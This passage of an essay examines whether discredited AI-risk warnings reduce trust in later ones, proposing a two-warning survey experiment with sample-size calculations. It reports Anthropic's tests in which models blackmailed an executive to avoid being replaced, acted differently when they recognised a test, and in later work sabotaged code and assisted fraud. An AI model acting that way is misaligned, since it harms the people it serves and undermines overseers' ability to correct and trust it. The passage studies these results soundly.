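The source in the Bayesian example either warns or stays silent. A source who instead states a low probability should lose much less credibility when nothing happens. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI disaster a 5% chance of occurring by a certain date, a rival gives it 0.1%, and the date passes without a disaster. That outcome had a probability of 0.95 if the first forecaster was right and 0.999 if the rival was, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.95. A listener who thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the first forecaster a 48.7% chance of being right.

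About 46 such failures, on separate dangers, would bring the ratio down to 1 in 10. For a forecaster who had said 90%, a single failure would bring it that low. If the disaster did occur, the evidence would favour the 5% forecaster over the rival by 50 to 1.

A distant deadline weakens the evidence further. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10%, spread evenly, expects a 1% chance in each year. Three years without a catastrophe are about 0.97 times as likely under her forecast as under the same rival's, so they are almost no evidence against her so far.

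An experimenter could use this arithmetic. If an earlier warner put the risk at 5%, the justified discount is close to zero, so a large drop in the response to the next warning would be good evidence that respondents discount too much. This works only if respondents take the 5% as an honest estimate. Some may think that anyone can say 5%, and that they can't tell from the number how the forecaster arrived at it.

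A reader of *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* distinguished a boy who says every day that there is a 5% chance of a wolf that evening from one who shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is above 5%. Villagers who panic at the first boy have misunderstood him, but they can be forgiven for ignoring the second, as people ignore oversensitive car alarms. A researcher may speak like the first boy but sound like the second to people who only see the headlines. An experiment that shows respondents the exact probability tests how they respond to the researcher's own words, which few people read.

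### When does a demonstration count as a false alarm?

These calculations all assume that the listener can find out whether the danger was real. For a misalignment demonstration this is often unclear, because the demonstration shows what a system did in a test and does not predict when harm would occur.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported tests of 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model managing email at a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but did in 12% of runs after the researchers made a small addition to it. No model misbehaved when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between its goals and the company's. Anthropic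 wrote that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

A critic can argue that the test forced the result, because the researchers implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach, which made blackmail look like the only option. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic itself called a harsher scenario, in which models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, "extremely contrived". *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an online essay, concedes that such scenarios can take hundreds of attempts to develop and barely resemble real uses, but defends them because they show that dangerous behaviour can occur under specific conditions. If the demonstration is meant to show only that, later events could not make it a false alarm. But a reader who took it to mean that office software would soon start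 blackmailing people might already consider it one.

Another critic might wait to see whether the behaviour turns up in real use, but the demonstration gives no deadline. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader complaint that claims of AI catastrophe can't be proved false, and say that the safety community has no standard argument for them to answer. A warning that can't be proved false can't have failed either, so a critic can't consistently call the same warning both unfalsifiable and failed. A vague warning can still damage the warner's reputation, though. In the comments on *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, one reader suggests that a warner who wants to be believed should give no timetable, and another replies that people treat someone who makes only unfalsifiable claims as useless from the start.

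The developers may also fix the problem. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the later model Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted no blackmail in any tested scenario after Anthropic changed its training. As with the millennium bug, people could disagree about whether the warning was exaggerated or heeded. Others might doubt the fix, because Claude misbehaved less in the original tests when it stated that it was being tested, and a newer model could have learned to recognise the scenario. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. So the warning about blackmail may be out of date even though the broader warning, that AI agents sometimes act against the people they work for, still holds.

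An experimenter has to decide which claim to discredit and check that respondents understood it. "The test was artificial" and "newer models no longer do this" are both true, but they give people different reasons for doubt. The experimenter should also ask whether respondents now regard the earlier warning as false or exaggerated, but should still compare the groups as originally assigned. People who accept a debunking are probably more sceptical to begin with, so comparing only them with everyone else would undo the benefit of random assignment.

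Most people will also learn secondhand that a demonstration was flawed. *Common sense reasoning about credibility* models a listener who judges a source's expertise and intentions while working out what is true. The model predicts that she can do this rationally only if she and the source share some knowledge she can use as a check. Knowing that broccoli is healthy, for example, helps her judge someone who recommends an unfamiliar food. People can see for themselves whether a forecast storm arrived, but few can rerun a blackmail test, even though Anthropic published its code. They have to decide whether to believe the critic as well as the warner, and a respondent who trusts neither may see little difference between a discredited warning and an unresolved one.

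### How the existing studies measure up

A direct test must show respondents an earlier warning, randomly assign whether they learn that it was discredited, show them a later warning, and measure their response to the later one. The table shows which of these four requirements each study meets. If a study showed only one warning, that warning counts as the later one.

| Study | Earlier warning | Random assignment to its being discredited | Later warning | Response to the later warning |
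|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, extinction headlines | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oxford dissertation, fear and hope | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brodeur and colleagues, messengers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Engagious, dial tests | No | No | Yes | Yes, without random assignment |
| Kestin and Soares, Harvard event | No | No | Yes | Yes, without a comparison group |
| AI Impacts poll, round with counterarguments | Yes | No | No | No |
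| Caviola and colleagues, Study 8 | Yes | Yes, by outcome | No | No |
| Caviola and colleagues, Study 9 | Yes | No, the harm never occurred | No | No |
| Kreps and Kriner, pandemic projections | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Wingen, failed replications | No, research findings | Yes | No | No |
| Dries and colleagues, vaccine statement | No, a reassurance | No, the evidence always changed | No | No |
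| Forecast experiment in Nautilus | Yes | Yes, by forecast accuracy | Yes | Yes |

The studies of AI messages mostly have the right-hand columns, and the studies of failure mostly have the left-hand ones. Only the forecast experiment has all four, which shows that the design is workable. But its participants could see the forecasting system's mistakes season by season, and none of them had to decide whether a warning with no deadline had failed.

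An experiment from the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that it is unsafe to estimate the cry-wolf effect by multiplying the two halves of the table, the drop in trust after a failed warning and the weaker response to warnings among people with less trust. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* showed unvaccinated adults in Germany real statements that scientists had made earlier in the pandemic. Some participants read statements that had turned out mostly correct, and others read statements from the same scientists that had turned out mostly wrong. In a pretest, this changed general trust in science by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect, and also changed how expert, honest and well-meaning people thought scientists were.

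People who trusted science more were also more likely to intend to take precautions, but the researchers found no evidence that changing trust changed the intention. People may have already made up their minds so long into the pandemic, and trust could matter more for a warning about something new. The experiment didn't include such a warning, so it can't settle that question. But it shows that a large loss of trust need not change what people intend to do.

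## A two-warning survey experiment worked through

The experiment below is a proposal that nobody has run, and its results are hypothetical. It combines research that discredits a claim with research that measures the response to an AI warning. The nearest precedent, from early April 2020, tested a shift from reassurance to alarm. In *When guidance changes*, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the latest official projection of coronavirus deaths. Before seeing it, a randomly chosen group read statements in which President Trump played down the virus, and the rest read neutral statements. According to *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021), people who had read Trump's statements found the government less credible and revised their own estimates of the death toll less after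 reading the projection.

Gretton and colleagues point out that the effect may have come from Trump's contradictions, or simply from a clash between his early statements and what respondents already believed. Their own experiment kept the two histories as alike as possible. One version said that months ago officials had advised people to wear masks, and the other said they had advised against it. An experiment on AI should match its texts just as closely.

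### The six groups

In the first session, everyone reads the same 150 words about Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test, in which a model threatened to expose an executive's affair. The text presents the result as a warning that AI systems could turn on the people they work for. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, then read 150 words of criticism saying that the researchers had closed off the model's other options and that Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. The other half read 150 words about how Anthropic ran the test, without any criticism. Haaland, König and colleagues (2024), in *Information Experiments*, call a comparison group that also receives information an active control. Here it keeps the time spent thinking about AI equal between the two groups.

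The criticism leaves out the later Claude model that attempted no blackmail, so that the experiment tests only one reason for doubt.

The second session takes place two weeks later. Within each half, a third of the respondents read a neutral text about how museums restore paintings, a third read a new warning from an Anthropic researcher, and a third read the same warning from a university researcher. The warning describes the well-documented break-in at Hugging Face and argues that people could lose control of AI agents.

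The experimenters could write the second warning themselves and then ask one person at Anthropic and one professor to approve it as their own view, so that both attributions are true.

The table gives hypothetical warning responses. Each is a group's average concern minus the average concern of people with the same history who read about museums, in standard deviations. One standard deviation was about 1.1 points on the five-point scale in the single-warning example.

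| History | Anthropic researcher warns | University researcher warns |
|---|---|---|
| Left unresolved | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Discredited | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Cry-wolf effect | −0.12 | −0.04 |

In this example, a third of the damage carries over to someone who had nothing to do with the first warning. If both columns showed −0.12, people would be discounting the subject of AI danger no matter who raised it.

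A simpler way to test whether distrust spreads is to ask people about it. *Shifting medical guidelines* describes an experiment with 1,263 people in the United Kingdom, some of whom read a message reversing the familiar advice to finish a course of antibiotics. The experiment tested how the reversal affected trust in medical guidelines more generally. But people who say they trust guidelines less may still follow the next one, so the AI experiment also needs the second warning.

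### What to ask

After reading the second text, respondents first rate their concern on a scale from 1 to 5. They then estimate the probability of a serious loss of control over AI, because the odds calculation that separates lower belief from lower trust needs a probability.

The policy question should mention a drawback. Respondents could say whether the government should test advanced AI systems before release even if this delays useful products by a year. Support for AI regulation in general is high, so a question without a drawback could make an effect hard to detect. Gretton and colleagues found that reminders of changed advice had no detectable effect on people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, perhaps because more than 80% already planned to get one.

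For the costly act, each respondent receives a $1 bonus and can keep it or give any part to an organisation that tests AI systems. The organisation should have no link to either source of the warning; otherwise the donation would partly measure trust in the source again. Respondents can also sign a real petition anonymously. Haaland and colleagues list real money and anonymous petitions among the ways to reduce respondents' temptation to please the researcher.

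Questions about trust in Anthropic come last, because asking about the company's honesty might remind people of the criticism they read two weeks earlier. Honesty and expertise need separate questions. In Gretton and colleagues' first study, reminders of changed advice lowered ratings of public health authorities' expertise by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.004), while the 0.31-point fall in trustworthiness was not quite significant (p = 0.055).

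The experimenters should also name one main outcome before they collect data, and concern is the natural choice. Five outcomes and two sources already give ten possible cry-wolf effects to test.

### How many people

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next. For an estimate to have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. This is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, how far beyond that threshold the true effect must be for 80% of estimates to pass it.

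If answers have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has n people, the standard error of the difference between two group means is √(2/n). Setting 0.2 equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) gives n = 392. Halving the effect to 0.1 quadruples n to 1,568.

The cry-wolf effect is a difference between two differences, so its estimate includes sampling error from four groups. With n people per group, its standard error is √(4/n), and detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 4 × (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² = 3,136 people per group, or 12,544 in all.

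| What the researchers want to detect | Size (standard deviations) | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to one warning | 0.2 | 392 | 784 |
| A weaker response to one warning | 0.1 | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| Cry-wolf effect that removes a 0.2 response entirely | 0.2 | 784 | 3,136 |
| Cry-wolf effect that removes half of it | 0.1 | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| Cry-wolf effect that removes a quarter of it | 0.05 | 12,544 | 50,176 |

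A response of about 0.2 is a fair guess for one warning. If answers varied as much as in the numerical example, the extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This experiment needs more respondents than their three combined to find out whether a discredited warning halves the response.

The two groups who hear from the university researcher bring the total to 18,816. Even then, the experiment would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the −0.04 effect in the hypothetical results. It would probably show that people discount the source that was wrong, but not settle whether a small part of that distrust spreads.

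Asking about concern at the start of the first session would let researchers remove much of the variation between people who were always worried and people who never were. If the first answer correlates at 0.7 with the later one, the four main groups need about 6,400 people in total instead of 12,544. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston recommended repeating a question this way in 2021 after finding that it did little to distort results. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* cautions that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional respondents. Leaving two weeks between the questions should make it harder for people to remember and repeat their first answer.

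If 30% of participants don't return for the second session, the researchers must recruit 17,920 people to end up with 12,544. At the $1 per person that Gretton and colleagues paid in their first study, the two sessions would cost about $30,000 before bonuses and platform fees.

The petition is a weaker test than the concern question. If 20% of people sign, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no outcome is 0.4, so 0.1 standard deviations is 4 percentage points. A warning that raises signatures by only 5 points could lose nearly all of its effect before the experiment was likely to detect the loss.

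### Warnings people have already heard

Pretreatment could weaken this experiment in two ways. Most respondents to the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed that month's warnings, so another warning may have little effect. Many people have also heard critics dismiss such warnings as marketing, so some respondents who read only the unresolved history will already think AI warnings are discredited, which narrows the gap the experiment is meant to create.

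This need not erase the effect. When Gretton and colleagues ran their first study in October 2020, participants had already lived through months of changing pandemic advice. Reminding them of the changes still lowered their rating of scientists' expertise by 0.44 points. But if the AI experiment found no effect, we couldn't tell whether people forgive false alarms or had already made up their minds about them.

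Researchers can reduce the problem by asking respondents, before they read anything, whether they have heard of the blackmail test and what they think of it. Because respondents answer before random assignment, researchers can then compare the two histories among people who had never heard of the test.

They could also replace Anthropic with a source nobody knows. *When do sources persuade* used an invented news outlet, so no respondent could already have an opinion of it. The researchers tried to change how credible people found the outlet, then had them read opinion pieces by its editorial board. But an unknown source has little reputation to lose, so the result might not apply to Anthropic or OpenAI.

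Replacing the break-in with a less publicised finding, such as the tests in which Lynch and colleagues saw models sabotage code, would create another problem. Those are also laboratory tests, so someone who has just read that the blackmail test was artificial would have good reason to doubt them.

An experiment in late 2026 measures how one more discredited warning affects people who have already heard several. Changing the materials cannot make these respondents like the public of 2019, who had heard few AI warnings of any kind.

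### Guessing the purpose

Demand effects, in which respondents give the answers they think the researcher wants, appear to be small in ordinary survey experiments. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, this did not change the results. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis worked only some of the time. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, with 2,254 participants, reached a similar conclusion.

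The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) passes on a less comforting explanation from the researcher Gaurav Sood, that people who barely read the survey won't notice the hypothesis and so can't act on it. If he is right, this inattention protects an experiment from demand effects but also weakens its warnings.

Mummolo and Peterson argue that respondents have trouble guessing the hypothesis partly because each sees only one version of the material. The hypothesis of the two-warning experiment is easier to guess, because someone who reads that a warning was badly founded and then immediately reads another warning may well think of the boy who cried wolf.

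A small demand effect could also matter more here than elsewhere. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, induced demand in 11 classic tasks and estimated bounds on its influence that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. They call typical demand effects "probably modest", which is fair for most experiments, but this one aims to detect an effect of only 0.1. Subtracting one warning response from the other would cancel out pressure that is equal in all groups, but pressure that affects only people who read the criticism and then the new warning would look exactly like a cry-wolf effect.

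*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* tested whether a dishonest researcher could manufacture results by pushing two groups in opposite directions. The pressure never reversed or eliminated a real effect, but it produced some false positives in larger online samples. Samples of 3,136 per group are large enough for this to be a concern, so a tiny cry-wolf effect in this experiment would be more suspect than a finding that half the response disappeared.

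The two-week gap is the best protection against demand effects. Haaland and colleagues describe follow-up surveys that researchers present as independent studies, with a different consent form and layout, so that participants don't connect them with the first. Respondents would then read about the break-in as if for the first time, among questions on other subjects. At the end they could write what they thought the study was about, and the researchers could check whether people who had read the criticism guessed differently. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects* and conclude that good design is normally sufficient. I expect the same here if the gap works, but I would trust the result much less if both warnings had to fit into one session.

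### A history read in a minute

Respondents who read about the blackmail test have done nothing about it, so unlike the villagers in the fable, who ran up the hill and found no wolf, they have no wasted effort to resent. Someone who changed jobs or lost sleep because of an AI warning may react far more strongly when it turns out to be badly founded. Real distrust can also build up over years, from many warnings by different people.

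For these reasons the experiment may understate the cry-wolf effect. But it could also exaggerate it, because participants read the warning and the criticism together, whereas many people who read an alarming headline never see the correction.

The delay makes the history a little more realistic because people have time to forget it, and they may forget a lot. When the economists Roth and Wohlfart showed Americans a professional forecast of the risk of recession, people moved their own estimates about a third of the way towards it, but only about an eighth of the way remained two weeks later. The changes in credibility in *When do sources persuade* lasted longer, perhaps because people remember whom they distrust better than they remember a number. If the cry-wolf effect is gone after two weeks, it is unlikely to matter when the next serious warning comes a year later.

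Respondents also lose nothing by saying they believe a warning, so those who have stopped trusting AI researchers have no strong reason to reveal it. The $1 bonus adds a small cost, which researchers could raise by letting respondents spend part of the bonus on a precaution after the first warning and then telling them it had been unnecessary, as in the weather game that *Nautilus* describes. For AI, researchers would have to invent the outcome, because nobody can show that a real takeover was never going to happen.

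Better evidence would come from what people do outside the survey. Haaland and colleagues recommend outcomes such as investors' actual portfolios, which few people would rearrange to please a researcher. For AI warnings, researchers might come closest by offering a form that sends a message to the respondent's representative and counting how many people use it. People who send a message still give up much less than they might by supporting a rule that could delay a medicine or close an employer. A survey can't reproduce that sacrifice or the experience of hearing alarms for years.

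### Who answers online surveys

Random assignment ensures a fair comparison among the people who take part, but online panels consist of people who chose to join. They answer many surveys, and Mummolo and Peterson cite research in which experienced participants responded less to treatments than newcomers did. Researchers can balance the sample by age, region and party, but not by willingness to take part in research. People who think experts lie may be both the least willing to join a panel and the quickest to dismiss a second warning.

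Inattention is easier to measure, but overcoming it takes a larger sample. If a fifth of respondents click through without reading, an effect of 0.10 shrinks to 0.08, and each group needs 4,900 people instead of 3,136. The attention check should come before the first random assignment, to avoid uneven exclusions like those in the May 2024 experiment on news articles.

### Inventing a false alarm

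An invented warning would suit the experimenters best, because participants would all agree that it had failed and none would have heard of it before. The experimenters could write a forecast from an imaginary laboratory that an AI system would cause a disaster by March, then tell participants that no disaster had occurred.

The objection is that the experiment might cause the distrust it is meant to study. Allowing for 30% dropout, it would recruit 17,920 people for the main groups, and 8,960 of them would read that an AI warning had been wrong. If the cry-wolf hypothesis is true, some of them would take the next real warning less seriously. Using an invented laboratory limits the harm because respondents will never encounter it again, but this won't help if distrust spreads to other sources.

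Researchers normally rely on a debriefing at the end of a study to explain it and correct any false impressions. Gretton and colleagues ended their first study with a page meant to undo the effect of the reminders by explaining that changes in scientific knowledge are natural. The page came after the last question, so the study couldn't show whether it worked. *When do sources persuade* reported lasting changes, which is a reason not to assume that a paragraph will restore trust.

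A two-session experiment also delays the debriefing, and the 2,688 people who read the criticism and then dropped out would never reach it. The researchers could send it through the panel company to everyone who started. They could also contact a few hundred people a month later, ask about trust and concern again, and publish the results so that other researchers who discredit warnings in experiments would learn whether their debriefings work.

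The design uses the blackmail test because real cases avoid most of these problems. Everything respondents read is true, though half of them read only one side for two weeks. The debriefing should supply the rest, including the later Claude model's improved results and the argument that artificial tests can reveal dangerous behaviour. The drawback is that respondents can reasonably disagree about whether the warning failed, which makes the experiment messier.

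Hiding the connection between the two sessions is a mild deception. Mummolo and Peterson argue that deceiving people to disguise a study's purpose may be unnecessary in many settings, but they tested single messages, and the second warning here would reveal the purpose. A reasonable compromise is to describe both sessions truthfully but vaguely, as surveys about technology and society, without inventing a false reason for either.

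### Legislators and AI researchers

A safety researcher deciding whether to publish a doubtful result may care more about the few thousand people who write laws or build AI systems than about the public. Those people are hard to study this way because there are too few of them. Even if all of the about 7,400 state legislators in the United States answered, the experiment would fall more than 5,000 short of the 12,544 respondents it needs.

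Caviola and colleagues recruited about 500 local policymakers for one study and 500 AI researchers for another. A sample of 500 split into four groups of 125 has an 80% chance of detecting a cry-wolf effect only if the effect is at least 0.5 standard deviations. That is more than twice the full effect that one warning is likely to have on the public.

A small sample yields more data if each person makes many judgements. A legislator could read ten short descriptions of warnings, with the warner's record, the evidence and the cost of the precaution varying at random, and say each time whether she would ask for a hearing. This would show how much weight she gives to a warner's past mistakes when they are spelled out for her, but not whether she remembers them when a lobbyist or a constituent calls.

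Legislators may respond somewhat like panel members, since judges and lawyers, like the public, found a decision to warn less justifiable when no harm followed. But they differ in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Legislators deal with the same advisers for years and know their records, which may make one mistake matter less. They also lose money and votes when they act on a false alarm, so they may be less forgiving than a respondent who loses nothing.

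Pretreatment is nearly complete among AI researchers. Most will have an opinion of the blackmail test before the survey begins, and many could name its weaknesses without reading the criticism. They can also examine the evidence behind a second warning themselves, so a warner's record should matter less to them. Testing this would require showing specialists a new, unpublished finding, attributed either to a laboratory whose last result they had doubted or to one whose results had held up. Both laboratories would have to agree, and the one with the poor reputation would have little reason to.
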